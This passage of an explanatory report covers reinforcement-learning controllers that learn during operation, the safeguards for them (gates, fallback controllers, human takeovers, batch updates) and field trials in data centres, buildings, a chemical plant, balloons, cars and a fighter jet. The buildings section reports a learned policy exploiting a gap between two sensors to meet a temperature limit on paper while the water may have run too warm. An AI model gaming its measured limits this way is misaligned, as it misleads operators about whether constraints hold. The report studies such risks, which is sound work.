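To learn about alternatives, a policy has to try actions with uncertain results, which is called **exploration**. Suppose a cooling policy tries an unusual setting in 1% of its five-minute steps, or about 1,050 times a year. If one in 1,000 of these trials damages equipment, the policy has a 65% chance of causing damage at least once in a year.

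Avoiding exploration also causes problems. Lippi describes an "identifiability trap", in which a controller that holds a system steady produces too little variation for the network to learn how the system responds. A long period of good control can therefore make a policy worse at handling disturbances, because its recent data contain hardly any.

The damage estimate is a calculation and is not based on recorded accidents. The real-robot trial by Zhou and colleagues provides limited evidence of the first step towards damage. When the robot learned with the method they compared with WSRL, it often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stalled there, and it failed all 20 final attempts.

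### Faulty reward signals

A learning policy also depends on the instruments used to calculate its reward. Suppose a water setting of 48 °F uses 10.4 kWh per step, but a faulty meter reports 9.4 kWh. The setting's value then appears to be −470 instead of −520, so the policy selects it over 42 °F, which has a value of −500. More data from 48 °F do not correct the error, because each new reading repeats it.

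Meter and sensor problems appeared in both the hotel and the cooling plants described earlier. Because of the way it learns, a policy in control would move toward settings with falsely good readings, but those deployments do not demonstrate this.

### Learning from a disturbance that passes

A policy can also adapt to conditions that are about to end. Suppose a cooling policy's nightly update moves its settings 20% of the way towards those that would have suited the previous day. If a building's doors stay open for three days during an event, the policy ends up about halfway to settings that suit open doors, and it needs another three days of normal operation to undo half of that change. An update of 2% a night would move it only 6% of the way, but it would also take 34 nights to make half the adjustment needed for a lasting change, such as a fouled chiller.

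Lippi gives a condition for the size of each update. In one dimension, it is

γ < 2/L,

where γ is now the learning rate and L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change. If L = 10, a rate of 0.05 halves the error at each update, while a rate of 0.25 reverses its sign and makes it 1.5 times as large. The proof also assumes that the physical system settles between updates. If it doesn't, the network learns from a movement that is still in progress. In Lippi's simulation of a single joint, removing the limit on update size made the network overreact to such movements and shake the joint.

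Learning from one sample at a time can also make the network forget what it learned under other conditions as it fits the latest ones. Lippi considers this harmless for a simple repeated movement, but recommends keeping a store of earlier experience for tasks that switch abruptly. Turning off learning altogether can cause problems too. Lippi reports that in earlier experiments on balance and walking, trained networks worked less well once they were in the control loop and needed continued learning to recover.

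The evidence for this risk comes mainly from simulation. The X-15 is the nearest field case, because the electrical disturbance had ended 44 seconds before the final oscillation began. But by then the aircraft was diving into denser air, where the control surfaces are more powerful and a high gain is more dangerous. The timing therefore does not establish that the controller had kept a setting from the disturbance.

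### The loss of earlier test evidence

Each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. With nightly retraining, developers can save each version and test it before morning. A policy that updates at every step leaves no time for this, so developers have to test the learning rule on the range of data it might receive. A rule that works on ordinary data may still produce an unsafe policy after a sensor fault or an unusual week.

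The X-15-3 is field evidence that a good record can fail to reveal such a case. The fatal flight was the aircraft's 65th, and its plan resembled those of the two flights before it. If the flights were independent and equally risky, 64 without a fatal accident would give a 95% upper bound of about 4.6% on the risk per flight. That calculation treats every flight as a trial of the same system. The MH-96's adjustment rule stayed the same, but the gains it selected depended on each flight's conditions, and the earlier flights could not show how the MH-96 would behave in an inverted dive after an electrical failure.

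## How can learning in operation be made safer?

Learning in operation is safer if developers decide beforehand what an update must preserve, then limit how far and how fast the policy can change. Whether it is more important to preserve the pretrained policy or the data used to train it depends on the case.

### Protecting the better starting point

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, split the best score that a policy reaches during fine-tuning into three parts:

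best score = prior + stability + plasticity.

The **prior** is the pretrained policy's score or the average score in the data, whichever is higher. **Stability** is the lowest score during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is never positive. **Plasticity** is the highest score minus the lowest. Suppose the pretrained policy scores 0.6 and the data average 0.4. During fine-tuning the score falls as low as 0.2 and rises as high as 0.9. Then

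0.9 = 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7.

The equation holds by definition, so it describes a result without predicting it. It also does not account for the order of events. A policy that falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.9 gets the same three numbers as one that rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.2. On a real machine the low point matters in itself, because any damage done then remains even if the score later recovers.

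The prediction depends on which starting point is better, the policy or the data. If the policy is clearly better, as in the example, methods that stay close to it should work best. These methods either use the 5,000-step warm-up from the previous section or keep the penalty from offline training. If the data are better, methods that keep training on the old data should work best. If the two are about equal, the choice of method should matter little.

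Li and colleagues tested this in 63 simulated settings, combining 21 datasets with three ways of pretraining. The prediction was correct in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in 3. In the other 15, either the prediction favoured one side and the result showed no clear difference, or the reverse. Always predicting in favour of the methods that stay close to the policy would have been correct in 27 settings.

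The rule is harder to apply to a real plant, because developers can measure the pretrained policy's true score only by giving it control. When the researchers used the value function's estimates instead, the rule was correct in 51% of settings and favored the wrong option in 30%. The experiments also kept the task the same between offline training and fine-tuning. If a chiller has fouled since the old controller produced the log, the log's average score may overstate how useful the data still are.

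Where the policy was the better starting point, the warm-up gave better results than the penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty reduced early drops in performance but also limited later improvement. A plant operator who cares more about avoiding a bad month than about the final score might still prefer the penalty.

### Realistic values and a mix of old and new data

**Calibrated Q-learning**, or CalQL, puts a floor under the penalty that CQL applies to untested actions. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, a method for training robot arms, write the penalty as

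α × average[ max(Q(s, a), Q_old(s, a)) − Q(s, a_log) ],

where a is the current policy's action, a_log is the recorded one and Q_old is the value under the old controller. Once Q(s, a) falls below Q_old, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty.

In the previous section's example, CQL had pushed the estimates for a humid afternoon down to −700, which gave 44 °F water a target of −696. If the old controller's value in those conditions is −500, CalQL has no reason to push the estimates below that. The target becomes

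−9.6 + 0.98 × (−500) ≈ −500,

so 44 °F stays level with 42 °F instead of falling far behind it. The floor is only as good as the estimate of the old controller's value, and it did not prevent CalQL's temporary drop in the kitchen experiments.

**RLPD** (reinforcement learning with prior data), introduced by Ball and colleagues in 2023, keeps using the offline data throughout online training. It starts with an untrained policy and draws half of every training batch from the offline data and half from the new data. Few plant operators would let an untrained policy run their plant, but developers can use the same mixture with a pretrained one.

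The half-and-half rule gives new records a lot of weight. A year of five-minute cooling data contains about 105,000 records, and the first day of learning adds 288. If old and new records each fill half the batch, the training procedure draws each new record 365 times as often as each old one. The policy adapts quickly, but if a meter is faulty that day, the day's records still make up half of the training data.

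*Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2026) replaces the fixed share with a weight for each recorded run, based on how likely the current policy would be to choose the recorded actions. If that probability is typically 0.8 per step in one run and 0.2 in another, the procedure draws records from the first run four times as often at the standard setting. The weight does not account for how likely the policy is to reach the recorded states, or for a record's age. Data from before a chiller fouled can therefore keep a high weight if the old controller chose the same setpoints as the current policy would.

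Another possibility is to discard the value function instead of repairing it. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrain the policy by imitation alone, then briefly train a new value function on the old data and keep those data available during online learning. They argue that long training on a log full of poor runs makes the value function too pessimistic to guide a better policy.

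In a simulated button puzzle, briefly training a new value function raised one algorithm's final success rate to about 70%, from under 40% with the inherited one. On three other simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did about as well either way. The brief training takes only 0.5% of all training steps, but it usually worked better when the new value function could already change the policy during that time. The policy that enters operation is then no longer the one that imitation produced, so developers should run the offline gate after this training.

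### Practising with faulty actuators

A policy may also have to control equipment that does not carry out its commands exactly. For example, a worn motor might deliver 80% of the commanded force, and a log from healthy equipment contains no such cases.

In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) introduced faults of this kind during fine-tuning. They used TD3+BC to pretrain policies for simulated legged robots. They then searched for the command errors that would hurt the pretrained policy most, limiting the errors to 30% of each command for a one-legged hopper and 50% for a four-legged robot. The table gives the scores with and without such faults, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

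| Training | Hopper, no faults | Hopper, faults | Four-legged, no faults | Four-legged, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 | 13.7 | 119.9 | −21.0 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 | 16.7 | 127.7 | 32.9 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned with faults | 84.3 | 83.5 | 130.0 | 91.6 |
| Online from the start, with faults | 80.9 | 57.0 | 34.4 | 24.0 |

Fine-tuning with faults made both robots far more robust. The hopper lost 27 points in normal conditions, but it lost almost as many when fine-tuned without faults, so fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the loss.

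Ayabe and colleagues reduced the loss by making faults more frequent when the score rose and less frequent when it fell. After three million steps, the hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with them. However, its score without faults was only 75.0 after two million steps, so the result depends on when developers stop training.

Within each run, the errors were a fixed proportion of the command. Ayabe and colleagues note that their method does not cover delays or commands that exceed what a motor can deliver. Weakening the motors of a real machine is also risky, so this training should be done in a simulator before the policy is deployed.

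### Limiting what the learner controls

Developers can keep the existing controller fixed and train a policy that only makes small corrections to its commands. If the controller requests 44 °F and the correction cannot exceed 1 °F, the plant receives between 43 °F and 45 °F, however bad the correction is. Setting the correction to zero immediately restores the old controller's commands. But if 48 °F is the best setting, the policy cannot reach it. Limiting the correction also does not guarantee stability, because a small correction that reacts to the plant's state in the wrong way can still amplify a disturbance.

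Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, instead give the learner full control, but only in states where it is predicted to outperform the other controller. They call this reinforcement learning in shadow mode, although their learner sometimes acts, unlike in shadow mode as defined earlier. In one version, the value function scores both controllers' proposed actions at every step, and the system carries out the higher-scoring one.

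They tested it on a simulated point that had to reach a goal, usually with a wall somewhere in the area. The existing controller headed straight for the goal and got stuck whenever the wall was in the way. The learner took over mainly behind the wall and handed back control once the path was clear. The combination did better than the existing controller alone, even though the existing controller still chose the action in more than 90% of steps. Without the existing controller's help, the same learning algorithm failed completely when the only reward was for reaching the goal.

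The value function starts with random estimates, so the learner can be given control before it has learned anything. In the tests, the version in which the value function chose between actions used more of the learner's actions early in training than a version in which the learner chose. Later, the learner can still get control if the value function overrates one of its actions. In the simulation, a collision with the wall left the point where it was, but a plant would need limits on what the learner could try. Developers could also train the value function on the log first and give the learner control only when its score is higher by a set margin.

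In **human-in-the-loop learning**, the policy acts under supervision, and the operator's takeovers become training data. Like DAgger's labels, the takeovers show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes, but the operator only has to act when needed. A success that follows a takeover needs careful handling, because the value function may learn that the position before the takeover was good, even though the policy could not have recovered from it alone.

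**Batch updating** separates learning from control. A frozen policy runs the system and collects data, developers retrain it offline, and the new version passes the gates again before it replaces the old one. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar cycle for systems that interact with people, with human oversight of the analysis between deployments. One version can stay in operation while developers study the data it has already produced.

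The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who acts during learning | Main remaining risk | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small correction | The fixed controller, with a limited adjustment | The correction amplifies a disturbance | Fast, but the limit caps the gain |
| Control by expected value | The old controller, except where the learner scores higher | A false estimate gives the learner control | Fast where the old controller is weak |
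| Human takeovers | The policy, with an operator ready | The operator reacts too late | Fast, but it uses the operator's time |
| Batch updating | A frozen policy that has passed the gates | The plant changes between updates | Slow |

Batch updating is the only one of these methods in which developers can test every version before it acts, but the testing takes time. If each version spends two weeks in shadow mode and two weeks in limited live use, the plant gets 13 updates a year, compared with 365 under nightly retraining. Each version also learns only from the situations that earlier versions reached, so a large improvement may take several rounds.

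### What real robots have learned

Most evidence for these methods on physical hardware comes from laboratory robot arms, because attempts are short and most failures do little damage. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley introduced HIL-SERL, which combined RLPD with a human operator who watched the robot during training and took over to correct it. They reported near-perfect success on most of their tasks, including assembly, after about one to two and a half hours of training per task.

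In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a method that updates a robot's policy in batches. The robot attempts a task with its current policy while people take over to correct some mistakes and label each attempt a success or a failure. The company then trains a value function on the collected data and uses it to mark which recorded actions did better than expected. It retrains the policy with those marks as an input and, in operation, sets the input to "better than expected" so that the policy favors such actions. The company reports that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

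FORCE aims to remove the human corrections. Zhang and colleagues first train the policy and a CalQL value function on demonstrations, then let the policy make some attempts and train on these together with the old data. During online learning, the policy proposes several actions for each recorded situation. If their average estimated value is higher than that of the recorded action, the policy learns to imitate the proposals that score at least average. Otherwise it imitates the recorded action.

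On a real arm, the average success rate across six tasks rose from 48.3% before online learning to 98.3% afterwards. Behaviour cloning averaged 45.0%. The tasks included opening a drawer, inserting a USB plug and cleaning a board. The average attempt also shortened from 115 steps to 39. Before online learning, the method did worse than behaviour cloning on two of the six tasks, so the early stages did not reliably improve the policy. At inserting the plug, for example, it succeeded 60% of the time, while behaviour cloning succeeded 75% of the time.

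Zhang and colleagues prove that the actions the policy imitates are at least as good as its average proposal, but they assume an accurate value function. With a faulty reward sensor, the filter that selects these actions would choose ones that only appear better.

Learning "without human intervention" means that nobody corrects the robot's movements during an attempt. Someone or something still has to put the cup or cube back and decide whether the attempt succeeded. In a laboratory, a person usually does at least part of this and can also stop the robot if it behaves dangerously. A cooling plant can't be reset in the same way, because nobody can restore the building's earlier temperature and the weather to repeat a failed attempt.

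The number of test attempts also limits the conclusions. The block-insertion robot in the previous section succeeded in all 20 attempts after fine-tuning. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, by the zero-failure calculation used earlier. FORCE's success rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per task. If each task was attempted 20 times, FORCE's perfect scores on five of the six tasks carry the same uncertainty.

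### Accepting an update only if old successes survive

A higher average score can hide the loss of a skill. If an update fixes ten failures and causes three new ones, the average improves, but the new failures may occur in situations where operators had learned to rely on the controller.

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, propose an admission rule that blocks such trades on a stored set of successful runs. They start with a frozen controller that makes a simulated humanoid follow a recorded movement, and they add corrections that help it recover from pushes. Each update works as follows:

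1. The developers push the robot harder until the current controller fails.
2. A search finds a correction that lets it recover.
3. A simple classifier learns when to apply the correction. It must reject every state in the stored successful runs.
4. The developers test the whole controller again. It must achieve the new recovery by itself and reproduce every protected run exactly, or they discard the update.

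On the stored runs, the classifier prevents a new correction from taking over in situations that the old controller already handled. Freezing the old controller would not be enough, because the correction could still take over. With the classifier, the old and new controllers start in the same state and the new correction stays inactive there, so both issue the same command and reach the same next state. The same holds at every later step.

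The researchers tested two movements on each of two simulated humanoid systems, with two updates for each movement. They used 192 pushes withheld from training. The original controllers recovered from 60 of them, and the updated ones recovered from 122, including those 60.

Preserving the stored runs exactly meant that the controllers recovered from fewer pushes overall. Without that constraint, they recovered from 33 pushes that the constrained versions did not, but failed on 11 that the constrained versions handled, and 8 protected runs no longer finished. Protecting only the runs that an update would otherwise have changed did not restore the lost recoveries, because those were exactly the runs in which the new correction would have acted.

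The procedure's success was also only partly repeated. In two further trials on one of the movements, each controller's first update was accepted but its second was skipped. An update could target only pushes from which neither the original controller nor the current one could recover, so the procedure could not target failures that an earlier correction had introduced. In the main trial, the first update had harmed one of the withheld cases. Li and colleagues had originally allowed no such harm, but they raised the limit to two cases after seeing the result and kept it there for the repeat trials. A gate for a real system would have to use a limit set beforehand.

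The exact guarantee also needs a simulator that always responds the same way. A real plant never repeats the same weather, demand and sensor noise, so developers cannot reproduce a whole run there. A live test would need enough repeated trials to show, allowing for chance, that success has not become less likely. Even in simulation, the guarantee covers only the stored runs. As that store grows, each new correction is allowed to act in fewer situations, so improvement should eventually slow.

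### Testing the learning procedure before it goes live

When a policy changes at every step, developers have to test its learning procedure instead of each version of the policy. This includes testing the procedure's **hyperparameters**, settings such as the size of each update and how often the policy explores. Trying many combinations on a real plant would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Sakhadeo, 2021), a thesis that grew out of a project to control a water-treatment plant, proposes testing hyperparameters in a **calibration model** built from the plant's log. Like the hotel simulator described earlier, this model looks up similar moments in the log, picks one, and returns the state and reward that followed. Because every response comes from a real record, the simulation cannot drift towards impossible states over a long run.

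Developers let the algorithm learn in the model from start to finish with each combination of settings, then use the best combination on the real system, not the policy learned in the model. Sakhadeo argues that choosing settings this way is more feasible than transferring a fixed policy from offline data. The model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks the settings well, because the algorithm still adapts to the real system.

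For a safety gate, developers could choose the settings with the smallest drop in performance during learning instead of those with the highest final score. They could also test each setting on records of a faulty meter or several days with open doors, to measure how far the policy drifts and how long it takes to recover.

In two simulated tasks, the method worked about equally well with different amounts of data and different controllers producing the log. It failed in a pole-balancing task when the log covered too few situations. For example, a log from a controller that almost never drops the pole would contain hardly any falls, so even an unsafe setting could look safe in the model. The log of a well-run plant similarly contains little evidence about the failures that a learning policy might cause.

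## What happened when learned controllers were staged into plants, buildings and aircraft?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and laboratories. Learned controllers have also operated data-centre cooling, commercial buildings, a distillation column, high-altitude balloons, cars in ordinary traffic and a fighter aircraft. Many of the results predate 2025 and involve older algorithms, but they show how each team handed over control and what it found.

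### From advice to control in Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started with a system that only made recommendations. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) report that DeepMind trained neural networks on historical sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. The team switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre to measure their effect.

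The 40% reduction applies to cooling energy alone. DeepMind reported a 15% reduction in overhead, which is the energy used by everything except the computers. A site with a PUE of 1.12 uses 0.12 units of overhead energy for each unit its computers use. Cutting that overhead by 15% saves 0.018 units, or 1.6% of the site's total energy use.

Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next stage, in which the system sent its own commands every five minutes. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently and checked the rest against the operators' safety constraints. The local control system then checked each command again. If the system violated a constraint, the plant moved automatically to a neutral state,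 and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google also restricted the system's operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

When direct control began, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline, and nine months later it was about 30% better. This comparison is weaker than one made by switching the system on and off, because the weather, load and equipment may also have changed. The published graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average, although direct control had run for less than a year. If the early averages included months before direct control, part of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average.

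Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to growth in the training data, from about 12 million to over 80 million examples in that period. The system therefore probably learned from data collected while it was in control, although they give no retraining schedule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of possible commands. However, Luo and colleagues describe the core of their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar.

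### Two buildings without a simulator

Luo and colleagues applied the method at a university campus and a mixed-use building. They had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller and no accurate simulator, so they could not test the policy in a closed loop before deploying it.

To decide whether a new model was ready for use, the team relied mainly on checks of its value function, such as the half-degree setpoint test described earlier. They drew on cooling experts and historical data for a few dozen relationships that the model should reproduce, including the extra energy a plant uses when it runs too many chillers at low load. The decision depended largely on the model's average error on these checks, and the team sometimes accepted less accurate predictions of the logged data to reduce that error.

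Even then, the policy's commands had no effect on the plant until an operator switched the policy on. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the policy broke a constraint by more than a set amount or failed to produce a command, and only an operator could give control back to the policy.

During live operation, the team found that at some steps no action satisfied every constraint, because some constraints conflicted. The rule-based controller also sometimes took actions that the policy was not allowed to take. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and Trane helped the team relax them.

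The policy learned while in control. About 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day, were experiments with actions that looked promising but whose effects were uncertain. These experiments were valuable because the old log could not show how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. To teach the model this relationship, the team trained it only on data from the policy's own time in control, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data.

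The savings of 9% and 13% come from a stronger comparison than Google's. Besides alternating the controllers by day, Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran close to capacity and the policy had fewer actions to choose from. Each trial lasted three months, so neither covers a full year.

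One of the policy's improvements risked making the water too warm. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. The policy learned to save energy by requesting 47 °F from the chiller, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. If the pipe's sensor was wrong, the water was already too warm. If the chiller's sensor was wrong and a technician corrected it, the same request would produce water at 47 °F until the policy adjusted.

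The 2026 survey describes this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 40% figure from 2016 is still the industry's best-known result for data centres.

### A distillation column that operators ran by hand

The automation company Yokogawa supplied a learned controller for a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, a task conventional controllers had not managed. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and, from April 2022, to ENEOS Materials.

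Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it with reinforcement learning. They checked the policy on past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then on live data, with experienced operators judging its commands. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 conference talk.

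This stage provides more evidence than shadow mode because the accepted commands reach the plant and engineers can see how it responds. But operators reject the commands they distrust, so nobody learns what those commands would have done.

The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active. ENEOS reported no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

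However, operators had considered taking over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They may have left it running partly because of the answers they received.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, counting the steam used to maintain the liquid level. Because the comparison is with earlier operation, differences in feedstock or weather could explain some of the reduction.

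Yokogawa's two accounts of the shutdown are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement presents it as a test of robustness, in which engineers modified the plant and could keep using the same model. According to the later account, a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the year of operation shows that engineers could update the policy successfully, but not that one policy worked on both the original and the modified plant. That account also says the policy learned in a simulator and Yokogawa modified it using operating data, so it apparently did not learn while it controlled the column.

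The controller is still in use, and in 2026 an ENEOS manager reported more than four years of routine operation without problems related to the model. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a later Yokogawa project with several learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (a chemical that removes acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. According to Yokogawa's Japanese announcement of CENTUM R7.02 (2026), AI functions will be a standard part of its main control system, with sales from 19 November 2026.

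### Balloons over Peru and cars in Nashville

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from stratospheric balloons that steered by rising or sinking into winds blowing in different directions. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned flight controller that had to cope with forecast errors and sparse wind measurements. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy learned in simulation with data augmentation, which creates altered training examples to add variety.

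Loon first aimed to build a learned controller as a drop-in replacement for its existing navigation controller. In July 2019, it flew two balloons over Peru, one with each controller. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target and used less power, according to Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons*. One pair of flights is weak evidence, because two balloons never meet exactly the same winds. Loon then ran a larger test over the Pacific.

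Loon then adopted the learned controller in its working fleet. The company closed in 2021, and Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* attributes the end of the work to cost. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the controller, but it cut short the record of its operation.

The CIRCLES research consortium tried to smooth traffic with cars that adjust their speed to damp stop-and-go waves. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes related policies trained in a simulator that used recorded journeys. In November 2022, the consortium put 100 controlled cars on the I-24 motorway in Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) explains that the team trained more than 150 drivers and sent them along two fixed routes, past a stretch of road monitored by almost 300 cameras. The team spent months planning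 how to run the cars safely and make them a large enough share of the traffic to affect it.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports substantial energy savings in simulation and concludes that further field tests are needed to determine the results on real roads. It also proposes that the policy choose only a target speed, while the car's existing adaptive cruise control controls acceleration and braking. The learned policy would then adjust the target of a trusted controller, as in the commercial buildings.

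Another experiment tested whether adding random noise to a policy's observations and actions during training would prepare it for such a transfer. On a scaled-down road, the policy trained with noise cut travel time through a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without it.

### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test learned controllers, which it calls agents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the ACE programme took less than three years to move from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft.

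Agents from four companies flew the X-62A in December 2022 (Trimble, *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*). They faced simulated opponents and carried simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take control. DARPA's programme manager said the team met no major issues but found some differences from the simulation results (DARPA, 2023).

In September 2023, the agents flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course would cover the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have to recognise a dangerous approach well before they were that close.

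The pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights cannot count as 21 repeated trials of the same software, though many of the changes may not have affected the agents.

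The published accounts describe new software being loaded between flights, which is closer to batch updating than to learning in the air. Flying against a human opponent tested the controller's skill but did not provide a controlled comparison with another autopilot. The aircraft was later used in other experiments, including a series in which, DefenseScoop reports, it carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data.

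### What the simulators and logs had missed

Nobody has published figures on how often real systems depart from their simulators or logs, but the programmes that describe the switch to live control in most detail all report surprises.

| Programme | What differed from expectations | What revealed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | The model predicted the log well but ignored the actions | Checks against expert knowledge | New choice of inputs and training data |
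| Commercial buildings | Written limits conflicted or were too strict | Missing commands and comparison with the old controller | Engineers revised the limits |
| Commercial buildings | Sensors stuck, drifted or gave impossible readings | Automatic checks and close monitoring | Engineers repaired or removed the data |
| Distillation column | The policy moved valves in unfamiliar ways | Operators watching live control | The trial continued, and engineers later refined the model |
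| X-62A | Some flight results differed from simulation | The first real flights | Engineers revised software between flights |

The checks on the value function were the only ones in the table that revealed a serious fault without live control. The conflicting limits would have been harder to find offline because they depended on combinations of conditions and on values that managers chose.

A simulator let the column's engineers train a policy without experimenting on the plant, though it didn't rule out surprises. Luo and colleagues had to experiment on live equipment, which produced only about 300 records a day, and the facility managers expected the new policy to match the old controller within a few weeks.

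### Savings and safety

The commercial-building trials provide good evidence of energy savings, although each gave the policy control for only about 45 days. An energy saving is an average, so a few months of data can measure it reasonably well, but a dangerous failure may be too rare to occur in that time.

Luo and colleagues also measured how often each controller kept temperatures and other readings within their limits. The learned policy did so about as often as the rule-based controller. This measure compares the two controllers directly, but it mainly covers routine excursions that the managers were willing to tolerate, so it provides little evidence about damage to a chiller.

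For the distillation column, the zero-failure calculation used earlier gives a 95% upper bound of about 8% on the daily chance of a takeover, based on 35 days without one. Four years without a takeover would lower the bound to about 0.2%, if the days were independent and the policy and plant stayed the same. But engineers refined the policy, and "no problems related to the model" doesn't rule out takeovers for other reasons.

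These records also describe the whole system, including the operators, limits and backup controllers. The ENEOS manager stressed that the AI was never the only safety barrier. If an interlock stops a bad command, the plant stays safe even though the policy failed. To judge the policy itself, an outsider would need to know how often the other safeguards intervened and how often they did so unnecessarily.

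### Which trials reach the public

Companies have little reason to announce a controller that saved nothing or that operators switched off. Suppose 20 companies test controllers that on average make no difference, and chance variation in weather and demand gives the measured savings a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only companies that measure a saving above 10% publish, about three will do so, and their reported savings will average about 15%, even if every company measures honestly.

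The choice of equipment has a similar effect. ENEOS looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work and avoided those where conventional control already worked well. That was sensible engineering, but a 40% saving there does not predict the saving on a well-tuned column. Luo and colleagues point out that most research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling has been done only in simulation. The exceptions they list are small, such as a single room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

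Outsiders have checked few of the figures in these cases. The data-centre, column and balloon results come from the companies that built the controllers, and the X-62A results from the agencies that ran the tests. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global account of the column's first four years. Some claims to be first also come from the organisations involved. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of applied AI at DeepMind, called Google's system the first autonomous industrial controller at its scale, but added "to the best of our knowledge" (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

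Uptime Institute warns that reported cooling savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. An operator considering a learned controller can instead run a local trial that alternates the learned controller with a well-tuned version of the existing one, as Luo and colleagues did. The trial would also be useful to others if the operator committed beforehand to publishing the result, including any shutdowns and overrides.

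## What have driverless cars shown about staged deployment in changing conditions?

Robotaxi companies test their controllers on public roads under permits, and in the United States they must report safety defects to a federal regulator. This makes it easier for outsiders to trace their setbacks than those of a cooling plant. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest record. In 2025 and 2026 it repeatedly had to restrict or pause its service because its cars handled unusual road conditions badly.

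### From a safety driver to an empty seat

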